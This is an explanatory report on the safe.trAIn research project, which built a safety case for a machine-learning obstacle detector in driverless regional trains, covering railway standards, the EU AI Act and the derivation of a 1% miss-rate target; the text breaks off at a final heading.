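# Safety argumentation for machine-learning obstacle detection in driverless trains

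## Driverless trains on open track and what a safety case is

A driverless train has no one in the cab to control it. Many cities have run such trains for years on metro lines separated from their surroundings by tunnels, viaducts or fences. On ordinary railways, people, animals, cars and falling trees can reach the track, and nearly every train still has a driver, whose job includes looking ahead and braking if something is in the way. From January 2022 to March 2025, a German research project called safe.trAIn worked on automating this task. Its obstacle detector relied on machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The project's main question was how to show that such a detector is safe enough.

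### Grades of automation

Railway engineers distinguish five Grades of Automation (GoA). The table follows the short definitions in *Safe.trAIn*, an overview by Fraunhofer IKS, one of the project's research institutes. The last column draws on Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote by a Siemens engineer.

| Grade | Who runs the train | Who watches for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver, on sight, without automation | The driver |
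| GoA1 | The driver, with some technical assistance, for example in braking | The driver |
| GoA2 | A computer between departure and stop; the driver starts the train and works the doors | The driver |
| GoA3 | A computer; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | A technical system |
| GoA4 | A computer, with no driving staff on board; a control centre can intervene | A technical system |

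The hard step is from GoA2 to GoA3. At GoA2 a computer accelerates and brakes, but a trained person still sits at the front and sees the track. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that railways can already buy GoA2 for main lines as a standard product, which the EU specified in full in its 2023 interoperability rules. At GoA3 the attendant may be anywhere on the train, helping passengers, and so cannot serve as a lookout. GoA3 and GoA4 therefore pose the same problem for obstacle detection, and engineers often write them together as GoA3/4.

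Metros avoid the problem by keeping obstacles off the line. Driverless metros have run successfully for more than ten years, but only in controlled, closed environments, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility on its part in safe.trAIn. For regional lines, Gurnik and colleagues list ageing infrastructure, freight and passenger trains on the same rails, no physical barrier beside the track, and frequent unprotected level crossings. Fencing the whole line and replacing each crossing with a bridge would be possible in principle, but on a lightly used line it would probably cost more than employing drivers.

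Railways are interested in driverless trains for practical reasons. Meller and colleagues expect Germany to be short of several thousand train drivers in the coming years, because older drivers are retiring and too few people are training for the job. With driverless trains, an operator could also split a long train into two short ones and run them twice as often.

### Where driverless main-line operation stands in 2026

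In April 2025, Zeller labelled driverless trains in wide, unconstrained surroundings "No product available today". Since then, the news has been of trials and plans.

The most advanced trial in Europe is of EDITA, a Czech railcar from the 1970s. The signalling company AŽD rebuilt it to run automatically on the company's own line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. EU-Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, calls it the first autonomous passenger train in Europe to be demonstrated in an open environment. Between April and early October 2025, EDITA covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers at up to 60 km/h, and AŽD recorded no software or control faults. The train stopped for a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car whose driver had ignored the stop signal at a level crossing.

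The stops are encouraging, but the company itself reported them, and AŽD published no count of obstacles that the sensors missed. A few encounters in one summer are also weak evidence of how often a detector fails. The train was not driverless in the everyday sense, because the law still required a driver in the cab, according to Rollingstock World's *Driverless rail bus trial begins in Czechia*. Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways* reported full autonomy only on certain stretches, with manual control for coupling and for moving within stations.

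AŽD and its partners planned another test campaign on the same line for 2026, with modules from several suppliers. Gurnik and colleagues concede that the European specifications for GoA3/4 are still incomplete, so the partners had to fill gaps with interim solutions. AŽD wants a second line in daily autonomous operation by 2030.

In Germany, Siemens Mobility and the national railway Deutsche Bahn are testing an automated version of the Mireo regional train that prepares itself for its runs and detects obstacles, according to Geekweek's *Siemens testuje automatyczny pociąg. Podstawą platforma Mireo* (September 2026). JR East in Japan aims to run trains without drivers by around 2035 (*JR East Eyes Driverless Operations by around 2035*, 2026). Another Japanese railway, JR Kyushu, already runs its Kashii Line without drivers, but an attendant in the cab watches for obstacles, which is the task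 a detector would have to take over. The American debate is still about metros. Washington and Los Angeles are considering fully automated lines, and Honolulu has one, according to McMurray's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

### What the driver has to do now

In Germany, Deutsche Bahn's guideline 408.2341 requires the driver at the head of a train to observe the track ahead, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead line, and to watch for irregularities that could endanger the train.

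The rule doesn't specify the distance at which a driver must have seen a fallen tree or a minimum size for the tree, and it doesn't list what counts as an irregularity. Drivers don't need these details because they have common sense. According to Meller and colleagues, this causes trouble for developers, because a driver understands intuitively what a safe distance is, but a detector has to be given explicit, testable numbers.

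The wording also refers to danger to the *train*. A lorry or a landslide can injure the passengers, but a person on the track poses hardly any danger to the train and is the one at risk. safe.trAIn gave its detector both tasks, finding heavy obstacles to protect the passengers and finding persons to protect the persons themselves. Project members differ slightly on the origin of the second task. Meller and colleagues treat both as part of the driver's present duty, while Zeller ties only the first to the guideline and calls the second "probably needed for public acceptance". This matters for any comparison with the driver, because it is harder to say what performance the present rules require in detecting persons if they don't clearly cover that task.

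### Safety cases, integrity levels and assessors

A railway has to argue that a new obstacle detector is safe before putting it into service, without waiting for accident data. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the train will brake in time for obstacles on a given kind of line. The developers split this claim into smaller ones, such as that the cameras deliver usable images, the software finds the obstacle and the brake command arrives, until a test report, an analysis or a calculation can support each one. The main claim covers only the stated use, so a safety case for a dry line in daylight does not show that the system is safe in fog.

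The amount of evidence required depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a class from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, that expresses how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorously engineers must develop it. The level is based on risk, meaning what happens if the function fails and how often it is needed. Zeller stresses that the level does not depend on the technology, so a neural network must meet the same requirements as any other technology performing the function, even though it is hard to analyse.

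An assessor independent of the developers examines the safety case documents and decides whether the argument holds. In safe.trAIn, the assessors were the TÜV companies, German inspection firms whose work includes assessing railway technology.

Four sets of rules come up in any European discussion of the subject. EN 50126 covers the safety life cycle of a railway system, from definition and hazard analysis to operation and removal. EN 50128 covers software and ties development and test methods to each SIL; its successor, EN 50716, advises against artificial intelligence. EN 50129 specifies what the safety case for an electronic signalling system must contain, and safe.trAIn used it to structure its own safety case. The fourth is EU Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (CSM-RA). It requires anyone making a significant change to the railway to show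 that the risks are acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or explicitly estimating the risk.

### Why a trained detector is hard to argue about

Zeller's team assumed that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles in open surroundings. Some other rail projects do not make this assumption, but it is understandable, because nobody can write rules that describe what a person looks like from 300 metres away, in rain, half hidden behind a signal post.

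The usual tool is a neural network, which performs a long chain of simple arithmetic on the brightness values of an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, such as a score for "there is a person in this part of the image".

At the start of training the weights are more or less random and the scores worthless. Developers then feed in images in which people have marked the right answer by hand; these marks are the labels. For each image the computer expresses the gap between score and label as a single number, the error. It calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction:

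new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After many rounds of training, the error becomes small. The developers then test the network on images they held back, because it may have mostly memorised the training images.

The program code of the finished network contains only multiplications and additions, and the same code could run a network that sorts photographs of fruit. Only the weights, often millions of them, make this network a person detector, and no single weight stands for "person" or "leg". A reviewer therefore cannot find the lines of code that fulfil a requirement and check them, as reviewers of railway software normally do. Engineers call such a network a black box for this reason. If every person in the training images wore an orange vest, for example, the network may have learned to respond to orange, and reading the code and weights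 would not reveal this.

What remains is largely to test it and count. When a detector looks at a scene there are two ways to be wrong. A false negative is a real obstacle that it misses. A false positive is an alarm with nothing there. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector reports:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a test contains 200 scenes with one obstacle each, and the detector reports 196 of the obstacles. Its recall is 196/200, or 98%, and its miss rate is 2%. safe.trAIn set its safety target as a miss rate of at most 1%.

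The formula for recall does not include false positives. A detector that sounded the alarm constantly would have a recall of 100%, but the train could never run. Most detectors have a threshold that developers can lower to catch more obstacles, which also causes more false alarms. A recall figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate and a description of the scenes in the test.

### The safe.trAIn project

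Siemens had been working on automatic train operation in open surroundings for some years. In 2018 it showed an automatic tram in Potsdam that could detect pedestrians and vehicles and read tram signals. The AStriD project did similar work in a tram depot, and BerDiBa, with twelve partners, tested sensors and image recognition for urban rail in Berlin. Meller and colleagues contrast BerDiBa's practical focus with safe.trAIn's focus on method.

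The project's budget was about €23 million, with a subsidy from the German economics ministry, according to RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies*. Siemens AG led a consortium of 17 partners, counting the two Fraunhofer research institutes separately. Siemens Mobility designed the architecture, built several of the detectors and recorded the real test data. Among the technology firms, BIT Technology Solutions generated synthetic images, SETLabs helped label the real ones, and Edge Case Research supplied a tool for collecting safety evidence; Bridgefield, ITQ and Merantix also took part. The Düsseldorf university of applied sciences developed measures of data quality with Siemens, and the University of Magdeburg was the second academic partner.

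Fraunhofer IAIS worked on finding weaknesses in trained models, and Fraunhofer IKS worked on the safety argument and the description of operating conditions. Both IKS and Siemens describe themselves as leading the work on the safety case, but Siemens seems to mean the overall strategy and IKS the formal argument. TÜV Nord, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Süd assessed the concept. DIN, the German standards institute, and the engineering association VDE looked for results that could become standards, which led to two published specifications.

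The technical work fell into five packages:

1. requirements for the safety case, from a review of existing standards and law
2. methods and metrics for testing learned components
3. the architecture, the prototype and the safety argument
4. the virtual test field and the assessment
5. standardisation and dissemination

The partners built their prototype in two rounds. The first round had four versions and dealt only with persons on the track, because data and experience for this were available, mostly from the car industry. The first version assumed ideal conditions so that the partners could get all their components working together once. Later versions added sensor fusion, monitors and the first empirical tests. The second round, in the second half of the project, had three versions and dealt with large obstacles. These were harder to specify, because the team first had to decide what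 counts as a large obstacle and where to find pictures of one. The last version combined the work on persons and large obstacles with all the documents for the assessors.

The project was due to finish in December 2024, but it ran for 39 months instead of 36 because test data arrived late and the specification for operating conditions took longer than expected.

Meller and colleagues place the project's goal between a laboratory set-up and a prototype, close to application but short of a product. Test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange, so the partners planned to get their proof mainly from a simulated environment. They set out to show the procedure, not to complete a safety case that demonstrated every necessary property or to get approval to run trains. The TÜV companies therefore assessed a concept and found it plausible, with reservations about its prototype state.

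## How the railway safety standards were applied to learned components

The first of safe.trAIn's five work packages, led by TÜV Rheinland, assessed how far the existing railway safety standards apply to a detector that learns from examples. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, reports that the standards apply unchanged to the train as a whole, but that the current software standard advises against machine learning. No railway standard covered the trained model and its data, so the partners had to draw on sources outside the railway standards.

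| Level | Rules | How they fit a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the railway | CSM-RA | Apply unchanged |
| Vehicle and its functions | EN 50126, EN 50129 | Apply unchanged, but the EN 50129 safety case needs extra material |
| Software | EN 50716 | Machine learning "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards; many other clauses unfulfilled |
| Trained model and data | No railway standard | General, automotive and German documents as a substitute |

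### The vehicle as a whole

CSM-RA, EN 50126 and EN 50129 deal with what a function has to achieve and what happens if it fails, neither of which depends on the technology used. The partners could therefore apply CSM-RA as usual, and they chose its method of comparing the new system with an existing one, in this case the human driver.

These rules also remain applicable because they contain so little about technology. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out that neither EN 50126 nor IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, covers the development of machine-learning models. A developer who follows these standards has a demanding requirement but no instructions for showing that a trained model meets it. In his keynote, Zeller compared the safety requirements with the metrics and thresholds used in machine learning, and asked whether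 the latter are really "evidence", and for what.

### What "not recommended" means for software

EN 50716 dates from 2023. The German edition followed in September 2024, a few months before safe.trAIn ended. The standard contains tables of development techniques with a grade for each SIL. The grades run from mandatory down to NR, for "not recommended", and a dash means no recommendation either way. Item 13 of Table A.3 is artificial intelligence and machine learning:

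| Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

Basic integrity is the class below SIL 1. A railway could use machine learning to predict when a door motor will wear out without conflicting with the table, as long as nothing safety-critical depends on the prediction. The table does apply to an obstacle detector that watches the track in place of a driver, for which safe.trAIn arrived at SIL 2.

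The reasons are in Annex C.3, which describes machine learning as a field still under development. According to the annex, there is much research on verifying and validating such software, but no generally accepted, proven practice. A later edition could therefore drop the objection if such a practice emerged, but Röhrig thinks the new standard has so far strengthened the railway industry's reservations.

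A developer may still use a technique rated NR (not recommended), but must give a justification that is specific to the application and can be checked. For a neural network, the developer would presumably have to explain why this detector on this train needs one and what makes up for the lack of the usual safeguards, rather than argue only that neural networks are good at recognising images.

Röhrig notes that even with a good justification for item 13, the project would not fulfil many of the standard's other clauses on required activities and documents. In conventional development, a requirement leads to designs for individual software modules, then to lines of code and the tests for them. With a neural network, this process stops early because no particular lines of code fulfil the requirement. A design document also could not have specified the network's weights, because no developer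 chose them.

A developer could comply fully with some other clauses without achieving their purpose. Testers of conventional software measure what share of the program's lines their tests have run, because a line that never ran may contain an undetected fault. A typical neural network runs nearly all its lines on every image, so testing it on a single photograph would give almost complete coverage but show almost nothing about safety.

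### The parts of an EN 50129 safety case

A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts:

1. a definition of the system, including its boundaries and exact version
2. a quality management report, on how the developers kept mistakes out of their work
3. a safety management report, on the hazard analyses, safety plans and reviews
4. a technical safety report, with the technical reasons for considering the design safe
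5. the related safety cases of subsystems on which this one relies
6. a conclusion

Learned components cause the most difficulty in part 4, the technical safety report. It has six sections, and the right-hand column below shows what each might contain for an obstacle detector.

| Section | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Overview of the design and its safety principles |
| 2 | Correct functional operation | Evidence that the intact system reports people and heavy obstacles as required |
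| 3 | Effects of faults | What happens if a camera fails or a memory chip corrupts a value |
| 4 | Operation with external influences | Heat, vibration, electrical interference |
| 5 | Safety-related application conditions | Rules for the operator, such as a lower speed in fog |
| 6 | Safety qualification tests | Trial runs under operating conditions |

Siemens Mobility's final report is inconsistent about which standard the project used. Meller and colleagues write once that the project decided to argue safety according to "EN 61508", the European edition of IEC 61508, but they name EN 50129 as the basis or model in four other places. EN 50129 is almost certainly right, because the partners adopted its structure and TÜV Rheinland describes an addition to the standard's technical safety report.

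The project's choice of measure may explain the stray sentence. Its target was a probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the detector fails when the train needs it. This measure comes from the general standard, IEC 61508, whereas the railway standard, EN 50129, uses dangerous failures per hour. The project probably took its measure from IEC 61508 and followed EN 50129 for the safety case.

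### Faults that only tests can find

Section 2 of the technical safety report has to show that the system works correctly when nothing is broken. Developers of conventional software gather much of this evidence before testing starts. They follow strict design and programming rules to avoid faults, and find many of the remaining ones by reviewing and analysing the code, so the tests largely confirm what they already had reason to believe.

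The faults here are systematic. A wire breaks at random, but a programming mistake is present from the beginning and has the same effect whenever the same situation occurs. A neural network has systematic faults too, since the same image will normally produce the same wrong answer. Röhrig nevertheless treats these as new classes of fault, because developers cannot prevent them in the familiar way or identify them by analysis. Developers have to discover these faults by experiment, so the methods that section 2 requires are not enough.

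The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests, although no set of tests can cover every scenario. Röhrig concedes that this is true of any complex system. But developers can often tell from reading conventional code that an untested case will follow the same path as a tested one. A neural network might detect people in red coats and in blue coats but miss someone in a coat with reflective stripes, and nobody could have predicted this from the weights.

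Testing helps most, but checking the data can also prevent some faults. Zeller and Schnitzer list methods for checking whether the labels are accurate, whether the data represent the operating conditions and whether the developers split the data properly between training and testing. These checks only make faults less likely overall, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code can often establish that a particular fault is absent.

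### Section 2½

The project addressed the uncertainties typical of learned components in an extra section of the technical safety report, which Röhrig calls "section 2½". This section mainly covers dangerous failures that the tests revealed and the developers could not remove.

According to Röhrig, a frequent reason why known failures remain in learned components is that developers have only limited means of changing what the system does without causing unwanted side effects. Known failures rarely remain in conventional software, because a programmer can correct the faulty line and repeat the tests. A neural network has no such line. If tests show that it overlooks people who crouch beside a signal cabinet at dusk, the developers can add pictures of crouching people and train it again. But this may shift all the weights, and the new version may overlook children whom the old one detected.

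The section is numbered 2½ because these failures fall between section 2, which covers a system that works correctly, and section 3, which covers one in which something has broken. In the example, the camera, the computer and the program all work as designed, but the result is still wrong. Car engineers call this problem safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It is the subject of the standard ISO 21448, which the partners also consulted. Zeller and Schnitzer think parts of one SOTIF-based argument for cars can be reused for trains, but warn that railway certification has different requirements.

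A laser scanner may compensate for a failure of this kind by detecting the people the camera misses. Alternatively, the railway may be able to do without driverless operation at dusk, in which case the restriction goes into section 5 as a condition for the operator. If neither is possible, the developer has to argue that the failure is rare enough to tolerate.

Arguing that systematic misses are rare departs from ordinary railway practice. Engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures, but they control systematic faults through the quality of the development process, because it is hard to give a meaningful rate for a programming mistake. safe.trAIn has to express systematic misses as a percentage because its target is a percentage.

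Röhrig also points out that applying the failure rate from tests to real operation remains problematic, because the tests are limited in number and may not be representative. If the detector misses crouching people in two test scenes out of a thousand, that rate could be much too low for a line where maintenance crews often work beside the cabinets in the evening.

An assessor could object that a section for known dangerous failures lowers the standard. It is not obvious that it does.

 

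If a safety case reported only an overall recall of 99%, the detector would still have the same kind of failures, but they would not be listed and the assessor would have less information. EN 50129 has no criterion for deciding when the listed failures are few enough or harmless enough, so the assessor has to judge.

### Further additions to the safety case

Meller and colleagues describe how the partners extended the formal structure of EN 50129 at system level by adding general material on machine learning and the results of separate safety cases for individual learned components. Each of these safety cases follows a list of known weaknesses of machine learning. This approach fits well with EN 50129, since part 5 already provides for related safety cases.

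The partners also added an annex table with the steps required in each phase of the AI life cycle, such as preparing the data, training the model and monitoring it in operation. The tables in EN 50716 have a column for each SIL, so a developer can look up which techniques SIL 2 calls for. The annex table helps developers remember each step, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly to carry it out for a given SIL.

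According to Meller and colleagues, the safety case has to cope with more uncertainty overall and works with relative rather than absolute evidence. They presumably mean that a statement such as "two reviewers checked every line of this module" is either true or false, while "97% of the labels in a sample were correct" only becomes evidence once somebody has set a threshold, which then has to be defended. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that this takes expert judgement, because it may be unclear how much a given weakness affects the safety of the whole system.

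### More than 80 documents and no recipe

The partners looked well beyond the railway sector for guidance on the model itself. Meller and colleagues report more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources with advice on using AI in safety functions. The partners found too little reliable experience with most of these to recommend how to apply them at a particular safety integrity level (SIL).

They paid special attention to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI from 2024. It classifies AI by technology and by use. There are three technology classes:

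- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards do not fully suffice, but engineers can identify the properties that the technology needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III: engineers cannot yet identify such properties and methods.

The usage levels run from A to D. At level A1, the AI can make automatic decisions within a safety-related system. At A2, it is part of such a system but doesn't make the system's decisions, as with a diagnostic aid. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI has no safety function but could indirectly affect one, and at level D, sufficient separation prevents even an indirect effect.

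An obstacle detector that triggers the brakes belongs at A1. Its technology class is harder to determine. A deep neural network with millions of weights is clearly not in class I, and much of safe.trAIn's work is effectively an attempt to show that it can be in class II rather than class III.

Meller and colleagues draw on the warning in TR 5469 that safety is hardest to establish where learned parameters are too complex to understand, analyse and verify. They conclude that developers should divide the perception task into smaller parts and develop and test each separately. Conventional safety methods should cover as many parts as possible, leaving less complexity to the learned component. This is sensible advice, but recognising people in images is the part that is hard to cover with conventional methods.

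TR 5469 contains guidance but no binding requirements. A German edition became available in July 2025, according to DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025). ISO and IEC also began work on a successor, TS 22440, which they intended as a specification with requirements.

Three other sources supplied pieces of the approach or could do so:

- ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification from December 2024, sets out how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. Its life cycle has four phases: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the system. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil.
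- VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a German set of rules for autonomous and cognitive systems, published in six parts between 2021 and 2023. It runs from management and overall design down to the individual technology, and on to the time after release.
- The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, with measures, management requirements and a process for the whole life of the data. The partners concluded that developers must determine, at the start and again in each phase, which qualities of the data matter for safety and how much.

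Röhrig considers it possible in principle to use machine learning in a railway safety function with measures from TR 5469 or VDE-AR-E 2842-61, or with an adapted version of ISO/PAS 8800. But developers must show in each case that the measures are effective enough for the safety integrity level (SIL). The technology is too immature for ready-made packages of measures.

Learned components compare least favourably with conventional software when it comes to accepted development techniques. A developer of conventional SIL 2 software can choose an accepted combination of techniques from EN 50716, and the assessor will mainly check that the developer applied them properly. The industry trusts these combinations because it has used them for decades. Nobody has comparable experience showing that a given amount of label checking plus a given robustness test produces a SIL 2 detector. Zeller likewise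 finds no generally accepted "recipe" in the standards. He cites a 2020 guideline on testing AI, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, which describes the available AI frameworks and algorithms as "not qualified for use on the development of safety-related systems".

The partners also could not simply adopt acceptance criteria from cars or aircraft. Röhrig mentions driver assistance in road vehicles and the European aviation agency's guidance for machine learning at its levels 1 and 2. In both, a human still has a part in the task. The train's detector has to replace the driver completely, so it must meet much higher functional and safety requirements.

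The lack of a prescribed method also changes the assessor's job. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes a shift from testing conformity with rules towards individual expert assessment, and adds that the project did not examine whether the training tools were suitable. Röhrig expects that, for some time, developers will have to construct and defend a separate argument for each application. He considers safe.trAIn's own procedure too specific to its use case to become a standard yet.

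### How the EU AI Act reaches the railway

Zeller reasonably labels the obstacle detector a "high-risk application" under the EU's AI Act. Meller and colleagues write that the Act's requirements must be incorporated directly into development and approval, but the word "directly" is misleading.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Section B lists the laws on aircraft, cars, ships' equipment and railways, including Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B.

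The duties are instead meant to apply through railway law. The AI Act amends Directive 2016/797 to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed railway rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some fit the safe.trAIn approach well, especially those on data and documentation. Human oversight will need more thought for a train with no staff on board, because the nearest person able to intervene may be in a control centre.

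The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For a train manufacturer, the later date matters less than the date on which the Commission writes corresponding requirements into the railway rules.

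Until then, it still makes sense for a developer to prepare for the Act's requirements, as the safe.trAIn partners did. A train can stay in service for decades, and reconstructing the origin of the training data years later would be expensive.

### A common vocabulary

Applying the standards was harder because railway engineers and AI specialists use some words differently. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean checking a model on separate data during development to adjust its settings, while railway safety engineers use it to mean showing that the finished system is suitable for its intended use. A statement such as "we have validated the detector" could therefore mislead an assessor.

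The project responded with DIN DKE SPEC 99002, which defines terms for AI in railway applications. TÜV Rheinland chaired the group that wrote it, and it appeared in the first quarter of 2025. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) lists manufacturers, suppliers, operators, approval bodies and researchers among the intended users. Meller and colleagues credit Siemens Mobility with initiating the specification, while *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026) credits VDE.

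SPEC 99002 contains no technical requirements for algorithms or test methods, so it does not change the "NR" in EN 50716. It was intended as a basis for later standards. VDE expects the results of this specification and its companion, SPEC 99004 on operating conditions, to contribute to international standardisation.

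## The safety target of missing at most one obstacle in a hundred

Assessors can only judge evidence against a stated requirement. safe.trAIn required a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 1%, so the detector may miss at most one in every hundred dangerous obstacles. The partners set this limit by comparing the detector with the driver it would replace.

### The driver as the reference system

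To justify a change, CSM-RA accepts codes of practice, comparison with a reference system or explicit risk estimation. No railway code of practice covers a trained detector, so the partners chose comparison. They had to show that the new system is at least as safe as one already in use. That reference system must have an acceptable safety record and do a similar job under similar conditions. Zeller sums up their aim as "overall as good as driver". Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues had already derived the same requirement from European law in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (2022). The basic objective of the EU's railway safety directive is to preserve the existing level of safety, which for obstacles is the level drivers achieve.

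The law relies heavily on the "existing level of safety" without defining how to determine it. Rosić and colleagues explain that accident statistics are a poor way to do so, because most encounters with obstacles end harmlessly and are never recorded. Many of the recorded collisions happened even though the driver reacted promptly, so they are weak evidence of how often drivers overlook something.

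This makes the driver an awkward reference system. An older signalling device has a specification and a failure record, but a driver has neither.

### From the driver to 1%

The partners first looked at how often a train would need the detector. Meller and colleagues report that regional trains very rarely meet dangerous obstacles. They give the frequency as "< 1 Jahr" (less than one year), which presumably means less than once a year.

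This frequency determines which measure applies. IEC 61508 uses PFD for functions needed no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often or continuously. For example, a car's airbag can be judged by the share of crashes in which it fails, but steering is in use all the time, so a rate per hour is more natural. On the project's assumption about obstacles, the detector is like the airbag, so PFD applies.

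Safety experts in the project then used event trees. An event tree starts with one event, such as a person standing on the track, and branches wherever things can turn out well or badly. The detector may or may not report the person, the train may or may not have room to stop, and the person may or may not step aside. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. An analyst can compare a detector with a driver by calculating the tree once for each. If nothing else in the tree changes, the detector is allowed to fail as often as the driver. The project's analysis gave a PFD of 1%.

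Event trees are a tool of explicit risk estimation, so the derivation mixes estimation with comparison to a reference system. This is probably unavoidable when that system is a person.

The last step was to translate the target into a measure that machine-learning developers use:

PFD = 1 − recall

A PFD of 1% therefore requires a recall of 99%. Zeller explains that the project determines the achieved PFD offline, on labelled validation data.

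The equation assumes that everything apart from recognition works. A dirty lens or a lost brake command could also cause the train to miss an obstacle. If such faults went unnoticed in 0.2% of encounters, recall would have to be about 99.2% to keep the total at 1%.

### What the target means for a fleet

Suppose a train meets exactly one dangerous obstacle a year:

- misses per train: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century
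- misses in a fleet of 500 trains: 500 × 0.01 = 5 a year
- misses per hour: 0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

If drivers also overlook one obstacle in a hundred, 500 trains with drivers would miss five a year, the same number as 500 driverless trains. Not every miss causes an accident, since a person on the track often hears the train and leaves.

Meller and colleagues equate the 1% target with SIL 2. IEC 61508 has two sets of limits for the integrity levels, and the lower limit belongs to each band while the upper one does not:

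| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A PFD of 1% is exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and strictly it belongs to SIL 1. The hourly figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ is also just inside SIL 1. Choosing SIL 2 is cautious because it commits the developers to the stricter level, but it doesn't mean that the detector has to be much better than 99%.

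The hourly rate also depends on assumptions that do not affect the PFD. If the train met an obstacle only once every two years, the rate would fall to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the train met one obstacle a year and only its running hours were counted, say 4,000 a year, the rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is clearly in the SIL 1 band.

Rosić and colleagues expected a much stricter requirement. They proposed that the detector should be as technically safe as other on-board control and signalling equipment, and they discuss what a learned system would need to reach SIL 4. As a PFD, SIL 4 means missing fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. No driver is likely to be that good, so a comparison with drivers could not justify this requirement. SIL 4 makes more sense for the electronics, which should not fail at random, than for recognising obstacles.

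### ATO-Risk and the risk score matrix

Siemens cites another project, ATO-Risk, in support of the target. This study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, which published it in 2023, examined how much risk is acceptable when a train runs without a driver. Zeller describes the 1% as "based on ATO-Risk project and further analysis", and Meller and colleagues write that ATO-Risk confirmed SIL 2.

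The study used the risk score matrix from DIN VDE V 0831-103, a German pre-standard. For each function, such as protection against obstacles on the track, analysts choose an accident category that reflects the likely severity. They then look for barriers, which make an accident rarer or less harmful if the function fails. The matrix combines the category and barriers into a tolerable hazard rate, which determines the SIL. The method is semi-quantitative because analysts choose from described categories instead of estimating each probability. This is useful because Germany lacks the data for a full calculation.

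According to ATO-Risk, most functions of a driverless train would probably need explicit risk estimation, because there was no code of practice for them and usually no suitable reference system. ATO-Risk excluded obstacles that people deliberately place on the line.

Röhrig, writing for the assessor TÜV Rheinland, concludes that ATO-Risk's analysis of obstacle detection does not fully transfer to safe.trAIn. One formal reason is that the risk score matrix is little recognised outside Germany and is not yet part of CSM-RA, which the project wanted to follow because it applies throughout Europe. An event tree therefore seemed more suitable.

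The other reason concerns the barriers, for which part of the matrix argument uses periodic proof tests. In these tests, staff check at fixed intervals that a device still works. Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and staff test it once a year. On average a fault stays hidden for half a year, so the PFD is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.9%. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

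The proof-test argument doesn't work for a neural network that overlooks crouching people, because the network had the same weakness on the day it was installed and checking it every month would not make that weakness rarer. Röhrig therefore considers the argument unsuitable for a detector whose faults are mainly systematic.

These objections weaken the confirmation of SIL 2, but it is still somewhat reassuring that two different methods led to the same level. However, SIL 2 covers PFDs from 0.1% to 1%, so agreement on the level only weakly supports a target of 1%, at the top of that range. The two analyses were also not independent, because Siemens Mobility led ATO-Risk and TÜV Rheinland was one of its partners.

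### Do drivers really miss one in a hundred?

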